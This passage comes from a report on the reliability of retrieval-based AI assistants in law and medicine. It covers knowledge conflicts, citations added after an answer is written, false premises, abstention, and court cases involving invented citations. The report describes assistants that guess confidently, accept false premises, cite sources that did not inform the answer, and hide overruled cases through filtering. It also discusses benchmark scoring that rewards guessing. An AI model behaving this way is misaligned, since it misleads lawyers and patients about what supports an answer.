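where λ is usually 1. Suppose a patient's chest pain comes from a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, but looks like a heart attack. Confusing the two could be fatal, because drugs that dissolve clots can help with a heart attack but make bleeding from a tear worse. With invented similarities, the scores might be:

| Passage | Similarity to *H*⁺ (tear) | Similarity to *H*⁻ (heart attack) | Score |
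|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a torn aorta | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Treating a heart attack | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.06 |

A search using only *H*⁺ would rank the heart attack passage first, but the combined score ranks it last. The next table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of three small models on three sets of medical questions.

| Model answering | Plain search | HyDE | Two descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
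| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 47.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0 | 48.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9 | 54.7 | 68.1 |

Using two descriptions improved all three models, whereas HyDE made two of them worse. In 85 percent of the cases that the two-description method got right and HyDE got wrong, the top five passages from the two searches did not overlap.

These gains probably overstate what a doctor would see. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, was given the multiple-choice options when it wrote the descriptions, so it may often have picked the right answer itself and directed the search toward it. The baseline also looks weak, since Llama with plain search got only 41.8 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, less than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

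When the two descriptions are very similar, subtracting *H*⁻ can also cancel the evidence for the right answer. Byeolhee Kim and colleagues therefore tried reducing λ as the descriptions become more similar, which improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

Another fix is reranking, in which a slower, more thorough model reorders the initial search results. Together, reranking and query rewriting raised the score of the small medical model tested by Sultana and colleagues by five points.

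### Misreading the right passage

Finding the right document solves most of the problem for simple factual questions. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on more than 1,200 questions on topics including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. GPT-4o answered 47 percent correctly from memory and 94 percent when given a document containing the answer. On drug doses, it reached only 86 percent with the right document. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, so some of the remaining errors may come from badly written questions.

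Extra documents can distract a model. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 92.2 percent, but Claude 3 Opus's fell from 93.9 to 84.3 percent. Claude's accuracy on drug doses fell from 83 to 72 percent. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but harder for the model to use it.

Court opinions are much harder to read than these documents, because a judge usually sets out the parties' arguments, the lower court's ruling and older versions of the law before deciding the case. An opinion can therefore contain many sentences that look like statements of law but aren't. Westlaw's assistant reported that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in digital content they created in the online game *Second Life*. The passage described an announcement by the defendant,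 the company behind the game. In another answer, the assistant reported that a federal appeals court had found a law unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that the law was unconstitutional.

Better retrieval can't fix the errors an assistant makes when it already has the right passage. A stronger model might avoid them, and a separate check of each claim against its source might catch them.

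### When memory and documents disagree

In training, a model may also have learned an answer that conflicts with the document it receives. A legal assistant needs to follow the document when the law has changed, but a medical assistant should not simply follow a document in which a misprint has multiplied a dose by ten.

Wu and colleagues tested this by altering the documents. They multiplied doses and other numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names and places with increasingly absurd ones. Miami, for example, became Fort Lauderdale, then the invented city of Marisole, and finally "Miameme". They asked each question once without a document and once with one, and looked at the cases where either the model's memory or the document was right, but not both.

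| Model | Memory right: kept its answer | Memory right: followed the wrong document | Document right: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 79% |

In the remaining cases, the models mostly gave a third answer. In conflicts where its memory was right, GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer 61 percent of the time, while Claude 3 Opus did so half as often. These rates don't measure how often the models fail in practice, because the researchers filled the test with false documents.

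The models were less likely to follow a document when its answer was further from the truth. The original document gives the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug used to treat agitation, as 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 from memory. It kept that answer when altered versions of the document gave 3, 12 or 300 milligrams, but answered 45 when a version gave that dose. A plausible misprint may therefore do more harm than an absurd one, and a doctor would also be less likely to notice it.

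A model's confidence in its answer from memory also affects whether it follows the document. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens in that answer. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence, the models were 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Telling the model to use only the document made it follow the document more often, so an instruction meant to prevent hallucinations can make a model repeat a document's errors.

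The researchers built a fix based on the link with confidence. The software gets one answer with the document and one without it, then keeps the one the model is more confident in. Answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities, so the best version compares how each answer ranks among others of its kind. If the answer from memory is in the top tenth of answers from memory, and the answer from the document is only average among answers from documents, the software keeps the answer from memory.

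This repair raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent on a test split evenly between conflicts where the document was wrong and conflicts where the model's memory was wrong. The model followed a wrong document in 10.7 percent of cases, down from 30.4 percent, but kept a wrong answer from memory in 8.5 percent, up from 2.1 percent. At those rates, the repair reduces errors only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. Errors in a well-edited legal or medical corpus should be rarer than that. However, an overruled case or a guideline for the wrong patients also counts as a wrong document, and searches return these often enough that it is hard to decide whether to use the repair.

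Other repairs do the opposite and make models rely more on the document. *FIDES* (2026) reports results for two methods, CAD and AdaCAD, that compare the model's word probabilities with and without the document and boost the words that the document made more likely. In one test with altered documents, Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, followed the document 69 percent of the time without these methods, 78 percent with CAD and 81 percent with AdaCAD. This helps if the document contains a new statute, but it would also make the model repeat a misprinted dose more often, so a developer has to decide whether to trust the document or the model's training before choosing a repair.

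Studies differ on whether models favor their memory or the document they are given, mainly because researchers alter the documents in different ways. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two experiments. In one from 2021, models stuck to memory 47 percent of the time after researchers swapped a name in the text. In a later one, models followed fluent, convincing false documents 96 percent of the time. The paper also cites a test showing that the problem persists in a model newer than those of 2024. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2 percent on tasks that relied on its own knowledge to 33.7 percent when it received plausible contradictory documents.

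Retrieval may work least well for facts that change, which are often the facts professionals most need to look up. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which documents influenced models' answers least on facts that vary over time or are in dispute. The researchers had expected models to hold conflicting versions of such facts from training. Magesh and colleagues point out that in law, a model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about its exception, and may keep applying the rule even when the retrieved document contains the exception.

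### Citations chosen after the answer

An assistant can cite a source that did not influence its answer, though readers naturally assume that the answer came from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the source also influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that happens to support this, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this *post-rationalization*.

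Some products are designed to write the answer first and search for supporting sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested a model that writes its own citations, Cohere's Command R+, which was trained specifically for retrieval. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites the altered document is probably just matching words.

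When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12 percent of the time if the document was random, and 57 percent of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. The figure is the share of altered documents that were cited, and it doesn't show what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document may also have contained some real support for the statement.

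Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the method with an added control and found a lower rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents that had been trained with rewards for correct answers. Two cited no more faithfully than the model they were built from, and the third was slightly worse. A company that trains its assistant only to answer correctly therefore shouldn't expect its citations to become more faithful.

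van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see what triggers a citation. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other, piece by piece, and watched whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation.

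The model's choice of citation depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, though one would expect it to be if the citation recorded where the answer came from. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't rule out that the processes of citing and answering overlap.

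Adjusting the model's components also changed how readily it cited sources. Strengthening the relevant components by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, and weakening others by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 false citations. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent, which is still far too low to be useful.

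A lawyer may reasonably accept an unfaithful citation if the case supports the point, but a case that a model cites because the names match may well not support it. Adding citations after writing the answer can also hide the real source. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's assistant state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations in a second pass and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. In one example, an uncited sentence matched the text of a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. Such a filter would remove the bad case from the citations but leave its rule in the answer, so a lawyer would have no link to follow to the warning.

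### Searching again and checking each claim

An assistant that searches repeatedly can recover from a bad first search. In the plane crash example, it could notice that the results are about bankruptcy and search again for negligence. The evidence that repeated searching helps is mixed so far. In the medical evaluation by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, a second search helped consistently only when a filter also removed irrelevant passages, and even then GPT-4o did not improve on the exams where it already scored well.

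Checking each claim deals with errors that remain after the search. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that verifies each statement and its citations before writing the final answer. The model then only has to order the verified statements, remove repetition and join them into readable text. It could still introduce an error at that stage, for instance by dropping "in adults" from a sentence about a dose.

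In the cardiology study described earlier, such checks removed most of the known false claims, but the checker accepted some false claims and the rewriting introduced some new ones. Like the assistant, the checker had to search the guideline and interpret what it found. If its search returns the threshold for the wrong group of patients, the checker can approve a wrong number or change a correct one.

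## Do assistants admit what they do not know and correct a mistaken user?

An assistant can be wrong without misleading anyone about its evidence. Suppose a lawyer asks about a deadline and the assistant answers "probably 30 days, but I found no case on this." If the deadline is actually 60 days, the answer was wrong, but she knew she had to check it. If the assistant instead guesses 30 days, happens to be right, and cites an irrelevant case, it has misled her about what supports the answer, even though the answer is true.

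All the behaviors in this table can come from ordinary features of training or software, without the intention to deceive that lying requires, though we would probably call a person who did the same things dishonest.

| What the assistant does | Example | How it can happen without any intention |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without evidence | It states a filing deadline although the search found nothing | Training gave credit for guesses and none for blanks |
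| Sounds certain | It writes "30 days" when "60 days" was almost as probable | The texts it learned from state rules flatly |
| Accepts a false premise | It explains why a judge dissented when she had joined the majority | The model continues from the question as written |
| Cites a source that lends unearned authority | It links to a real case about a different deadline | The search matched similar words |
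| Hides a weakness in the evidence | It repeats a rule from an overruled case but leaves out the case | A filter removes citations to bad law |

We can therefore judge an answer by what it leads the user to believe, without settling whether a language model has intentions at all.

### Questions that assume something false

The Stanford legal test of 2024 included 22 false-premise questions. For ten of them, Magesh and colleagues reversed a point that a court had decided and asked for a case from the same jurisdiction supporting the reversed version. One of these asked for a Colorado case allowing people who represent themselves to recover attorney's fees. Ten more asked for cases supporting absurd claims, and two asked about a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten.

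| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, closed-book | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Lexis+ AI | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 1 | 20 | 1 |

The first three did better on these questions than on the test as a whole. Westlaw's assistant, for example, answered 73 percent of them accurately, compared with 42 percent overall. When the researchers asked for a case in which government negligence violated the right to due process, Lexis+ AI answered that intentional interference can violate that right but negligence can't, and cited cases for both points. GPT-4 had the best score even though it was instructed not to hedge, but its lead comes from only four answers.

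The grading was lenient, however. For these questions only, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as correct, because the case did not exist. An assistant could therefore pass without telling the lawyer that the law was the opposite of what she believed. Ask Practical Law AI mostly refused to answer without even reporting a failed search, which also left her mistake uncorrected.

Ask Practical Law AI did not always refuse to answer. In an earlier trial that isn't part of the results, the researchers asked it a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage. The assistant accepted the premise and added more false information about the case.

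Ordinary questions can contain false premises too. One question in the Stanford test came from a 2010 Supreme Court case about how long employees have to sue after being fired for reporting fraud against the government. Congress had since amended the law, so the question's premise was outdated. Lexis+ AI pointed this out and cited the new text.

In most of the 22 legal questions, the lawyer asked directly about the false idea, so a search for support had a good chance of exposing it. A patient's false belief is often in the background of a question about something else. Suppose a man wrongly believes that his cancer can't be treated, says so, and asks how to manage the pain. An assistant could give him entirely accurate advice about pain relief and still leave him believing that treatment is hopeless.

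In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), models generally did well on real questions from cancer patients. GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 4.13, compared with 3.20 for answers by human social workers. But physicians noticed that when a question contained a false assumption, the models often answered it without correcting the patient.

The researchers then built a test around this weakness. One language model wrote questions in the voice of patients, based on common myths about cancer, another answered them, and a third checked whether the answers dealt with the myth. Cancer physicians reviewed the questions. Because the process is meant to find questions that models answer badly, a failure rate on this test would overstate how often models fail ordinary patients.

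*MedRedFlag* (2026) uses real exchanges in which a physician redirected a patient instead of simply answering the question. A language model extracts the assumption that the physician rejected or corrected. This method collects mistakes that real patients made, but leaves out any that the physician missed.

Uncorrected false premises probably do the most harm to people without professional training, a point Magesh and colleagues make about people who go to court without a lawyer. A lawyer who asks about a nonexistent rule may notice the mistake when she reads the cases, but a tenant fighting an eviction may never read them.

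### A real case for an invented judge

Lexis+ AI handled most false premises well, but it failed both questions about the fictional Judge Wilgarten. Magesh and colleagues reproduce one exchange, in which they asked for some of his notable opinions. Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia. Judge Brinkema wrote that decision, and it was hardly notable, since only one decision outside the same litigation had cited it. The assistant's summary mentioned a Judge Ellis, whose earlier ruling the plaintiff was trying to appeal.

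The researchers suspect that the search matched the wrong words. The 900-word order mentions "judge" about nine times, and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. A search that ranks passages by similarity always has a top result, even when nothing in the corpus is relevant. Unless a cutoff removes that result, the model receives it and can base an answer on it.

The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense LexisNexis advertised, because it linked to a real case. The link also makes the mistake more convincing, because a lawyer who clicked it would find a genuine opinion and would have to check the judge's name to see that it was the wrong opinion.

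None of the other systems hallucinated on the two Wilgarten questions. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, while Westlaw's assistant and GPT-4 answered accurately. GPT-4 had no documents, so it could not have retrieved *Luther v. Locke*. Two questions are weak evidence, but a larger study also suggests that documents can make a model less likely to admit that it has no answer.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

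*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates questions by whether the documents given to the model, called the context, are sufficient to answer them. The context is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information it contains.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A document stating only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because Paris could be the city in Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille last weekend.

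Software can apply this label without being given the right answer, so an assistant could use it while answering a real question. But this also means that wrong documents can count as sufficient, such as an overruled opinion that clearly answers a lawyer's question.

The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example so that it could label questions automatically. Its labels matched human labels in 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the documents matched the human labels in 81 percent, and that method requires knowing the answer beforehand.

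They then tested several models on general-knowledge questions. In one set, which requires combining several facts, the documents were insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions. The next table shows how often three of the models abstained.

| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents answered many of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that even unhelpful documents may make a model more confident, but they did not test this explanation directly. The effect also differs between models, since GPT-4o's rate hardly changed.

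Refusing whenever the documents are insufficient would also block correct answers. The leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly. Some answers came from training, some needed only one missing fact that the documents supplied, and some were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. A lawyer might accept losing these answers, because an answer from memory has no source she can cite.

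Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals. For commercial models such as Gemini, the process works like this:

1. The model gives its two most likely answers, with its own estimate of the probability that each is correct. The software keeps the more probable one.
2. A smaller model labels the documents as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A simple statistical formula combines the probability and the label into a score for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination.
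4. The assistant answers only if that risk is below a chosen cutoff.

A hospital could set a strict cutoff and accept more refusals, while a company using the assistant to brainstorm could set a loose one. Using the label along with the model's confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percent. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70 percent of one set of questions, the gain was over 5 percent, or roughly four more correct answers for every 70 given.

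The label didn't always help. On the hardest set, Gemma 27B, a smaller model, got only 18.4 percent right, and the label added nothing to its confidence score. The models date from 2024, and the researchers left out false-premise questions, so the results don't show whether the method would have caught the Wilgarten error.

### What a refusal costs

How readily an assistant should refuse to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In a made-up example, two assistants each receive 100 questions. One refuses 40, answers 54 correctly and gets 6 wrong. The other refuses 5, answers 76 correctly and gets 19 wrong.

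If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*c*, the cautious assistant scores 54 − 6*c* and the bold one 76 − 19*c*.

| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 76 |
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 3 | 36 | 19 |
| 9 | 0 | −95 |

The two are equally good when *c* is 22 ÷ 13, or about 1.7. If a correct answer saves a programmer ten minutes and a wrong one wastes ten before she notices it, *c* is 1 and she should choose the bold assistant. A doctor who might act on a wrong dose should choose the cautious one. When *c* is 9, even the cautious assistant is no better than having none, and above that it does more harm than good.

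We can apply the same calculation to the Stanford results, counting incomplete answers as zero. Lexis+ AI scores higher than both Thomson Reuters products at any value of *c*, because it gave more accurate answers than either and no more hallucinated ones. Ask Practical Law AI scores higher than Westlaw's assistant only when *c* is above about 1.4, and by then both scores are negative. So its frequent refusals did not make it a good choice for cautious lawyers, at least on these hard questions. Everyday questions might give a different result.

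### Do ordinary tests reward guessing?

Most tests of language models set *c* to zero, so they would rank the bold assistant first, by 76 to 54, no matter how harmful its mistakes were. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for the hallucinations that survive later training. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers only right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, but may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

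Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive. If a search fails to produce a convincing answer, guessing still scores better than admitting it.

Kalai and colleagues don't think that adding special hallucination tests will be enough, because developers would still compete on the main ones. They want those tests to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues would give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer that depends on the threshold. With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), a model that has probability *p* of being right can expect

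*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75 percent the penalty is 3, although the preprint gives it as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. Some school exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

A version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), states the claim in its title. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* comments that the idea itself isn't new, only the claim that changing training and evaluation could fix the problem.

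The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't measure how strongly test scores shape the models that companies release. The preprint describes models as "always in 'test-taking' mode", which seems too strong, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84 percent of questions when it had no documents, even though the usual tests give no credit for abstaining.

The proposed fix also requires a model to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. According to Kalai and colleagues, models are often good at this after their first round of training, but later training can make them worse. A model could also respond to a stated penalty by refusing more questions overall, rather than the ones it is likely to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on stated scoring rules in open models, makes this distinction in its title.

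Teaching a model to abstain is difficult too. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. The models often answered more questions correctly after training, but they still hallucinated more often than they abstained. In some versions, Mistral 3 abstained more but answered fewer questions correctly.

A threshold can't stop errors that a model makes with high confidence. If an assistant misreads a Supreme Court opinion and assigns its reading a probability of 95 percent, it will answer at any threshold below that. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors alike. A test could use a higher threshold for questions about doses than for those about publication dates, but someone would have to choose each one.

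### Missing citations to overruled cases

Better scoring also wouldn't fix problems in the software around the model. For example, Magesh and colleagues suspect that citations are missing from Westlaw's answers because a filter leaves out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. A red flag means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point.

The researchers inferred this without seeing the company's software. Their main evidence is that none of the answers they graded cited a red-flagged case, although the assistant sometimes discussed such cases without citing them.

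The earlier Missouri example came from a question about the equity clean-up doctrine. Courts once handled claims for money separately from claims for "equitable" remedies, such as an order to stop doing something. The doctrine lets a court hearing an equitable claim also decide the related money claim. Westlaw's assistant stated this rule with a proper citation, but then added an exception, with no citation, for cases where the facts behind the equitable claim "fail of establishment".

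The same words appeared in a 2003 Missouri appeals court decision listed among the search results below the answer. The state's supreme court overruled that decision on this issue in 2004, criticizing the exception because it could force the parties into a second trial. A Missouri lawyer who relied on the assistant's answer might tell a client to prepare for a second trial that the law no longer requires.

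The model may instead have learned the exception in training, or simply failed to cite the case. But if the researchers are right, the filter makes the least reliable statements the hardest to check. Without a link to the case and its red flag, a lawyer would have to search the list of results or research the point from scratch. She might also take the missing citation as a sign that the rule is too well known to need one.

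The filter's designers may well have meant to protect lawyers from bad law. To do that, the software would have to remove the statement that depends on the overruled case along with the citation, or keep the citation and show the flag next to it. Thomson Reuters's current assistant reportedly records every source it reads. Lawyers could spot this kind of gap themselves if they can see which passage led to each sentence.

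## Do professionals catch the errors?

An assistant's error does little harm if the user notices it in time. The errors that lawyers miss are unusually well documented, because a judge who finds an invented case in a brief will often write a public order about it. There is rarely a comparable public record when a doctor follows a wrong dose.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that AI should be judged by comparing lawyers who use it with similar lawyers who don't, not by testing it alone. He and his colleagues have run a similar comparison with law students.

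### A trial with law students

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had students do six legal tasks with Vincent AI, with o1-preview or with no AI. Vincent AI, then owned by vLex, is a legal assistant with retrieval. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early general model that reasons before it answers. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a memo and analyzing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

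A computer sorted the students into three groups, and each group did two tasks in each condition. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), sets out the rotation:

| Group | Tasks 1 and 4 | Tasks 2 and 5 | Tasks 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
| B | o1-preview | No AI | Vincent AI |
| C | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |

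This design keeps a group of unusually good students from favoring one tool, because every group used both tools and also worked without them.

The team planned for 153 students. The actual number was 127, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), the law school's magazine, and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* With either number, about 40 to 45 students did each task in each condition.

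Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and the researchers averaged the five scores. Students reported how many minutes they took, and productivity was the average score divided by that number.

Vincent and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50 to 130 percent in the published version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The preprint gave separate ranges of 38 to 115 percent for Vincent and 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), reported that GPT-4 gave students a similarly large gain in speed but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

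Productivity is an awkward measure for legal work, though. Suppose a student without AI earns a 4 in 120 minutes, and another with AI earns a 3 in 45 minutes. The second is twice as productive by this measure, even though a partner would prefer the first memo. The average score can also hide a serious error. If an invented case lowers a memo's accuracy score from 6 to 1, and the memo earns 6 on everything else, its average falls only to 5.

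According to the preprint, students using o1-preview handed in work containing some hallucinations, while those using Vincent had roughly as many in their work as students with no AI. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), by Vincent's vendor, vLex, claims that Vincent produced even fewer hallucinations than the students did on their own. The researchers treated the two numbers as about equal, which is the safer reading.

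This is encouraging, but it could mean either that Vincent made few errors on these tasks or that it made more and the students removed them. The number of errors in the finished work doesn't show which happened, and a lawyer needs to know that to decide how carefully to check. If the students caught the errors, she would have to do the same to keep them out of her briefs.

Schwarcz and colleagues registered the trial on December 20, 2024, more than six weeks after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their measures before seeing any results. They disclose that OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their products but no money. Two law firms and the two universities paid for the study.

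Practicing lawyers might do better or worse than the students. An experienced lawyer is more likely to notice a rule that sounds wrong in her own field, but the students had just been trained on the tools and had no clients or other deadlines to distract them. The tools have also changed. Vincent ran on GPT-4o at the time, and o1-preview is two years old. Newer models may make fewer errors, but users won't necessarily catch a larger share of them.

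Professionals might catch fewer of the errors as a tool improves, because automation bias is likely to grow. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Suppose an assistant gets 10 percent of citations wrong and a wary lawyer catches nine in ten of the errors. When she files, 1 percent of the citations are still wrong. If a better version gets only 1 percent wrong but she stops checking, she still files with 1 percent wrong.

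Lawyers who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it. Four Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, tested this in a trial with about 100 students, published in April 2026, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, students who used AI early in the process did better later, even after losing access to it. That is evidence against a quick loss of skill, but a short experiment can't show what ten years of practice with AI would do.

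### Errors that reached the courts

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known failure to check a model's output, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals court decisions have since quoted his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" ChatGPT had no legal corpus, so a specialized tool might prevent a repeat.

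*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) suggests, though not conclusively, that professionals don't reliably catch the errors. Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, a firm with more than 1,000 lawyers. They put the material into a brief without checking it or knowing that it came from AI. ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* reports that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and that at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

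Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, noticed two bad citations and emailed the lawyers. They removed those two but refiled the brief with other errors still in it. He later ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He admitted that the brief had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him until he looked up the decisions, and that he had almost put false material into an order.

Copeland named three tools: CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, which belong to Thomson Reuters, and Google Gemini, a general assistant. Nobody outside the firm can tell which one invented the cases, so *Lacey* is better evidence about how lawyers work together than about any one tool. The K&L Gates lawyers trusted a colleague, who had trusted the software, and after the judge's warning they fixed only the errors he had pointed out.

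*United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal from Kentucky, provides clearer evidence about a specialized tool. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs by Steven Howe, whom the government was paying to represent a defendant who could not afford a lawyer. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that the first brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results."

Every authority in question was real, but three of the quotations weren't. The briefs also misstated what two cases had decided. The trial judge had increased Farris's sentence range for his leading role in a drug operation. Howe's main brief claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed such an increase on similar facts in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. Westlaw's assistant made the same kind of mistake about *Robers* in the Stanford test.

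Howe told the court that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he then spent six hours adding to it. Despite that time and 40 years of practice without being disciplined, he missed errors in the draft because he did not adequately check what was already there. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

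The most persistent failure was in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute before Judge Failla in New York. In June 2025 Steven Feldman filed a brief for the defendant Affable. It cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words he quoted. Another defendant's lawyer sent him a list of the errors, and Feldman asked that lawyer to check his next draft.

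When Judge Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself, his response attributed another false quotation to *Mata*. The words came from an article about the case. He then submitted a proposed reply brief that cited a nonexistent decision, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* He had meant to cite a case with a similar name, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

Feldman said he put the first brief through three rounds of review, all with AI programs, and suggested that one of the programs might have introduced the errors. Failla did not believe that explanation and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that he had never verified them. If he did run the three reviews, they failed to stop at least 13 invented cases. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client without ruling on the merits of its defense.

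Judges can miss these errors too. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent appeals court decision and quoted invented passages of a statute, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A law clerk had used an AI tool. The judge called the errors "clerical," but in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit sent the case to another judge.

### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

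Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. It listed about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and judges had written about 90 percent of them that year. By November 2026 it listed more than 2,000, Hicks reports, and more than 800 of those involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others involved people representing themselves.

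A lawyer can't tell from these numbers how likely her assistant is to mislead her, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. If there were 800 faulty filings, the error rate would be 1 percent out of a total of 80,000, but 0.01 percent out of 8 million.

The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but didn't write about, but some collections include cases in which AI may have played no part. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected and disputed incidents along with confirmed ones. Lee classes 64 percent of the 100 British entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18 percent as involving lawyers or their firms. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

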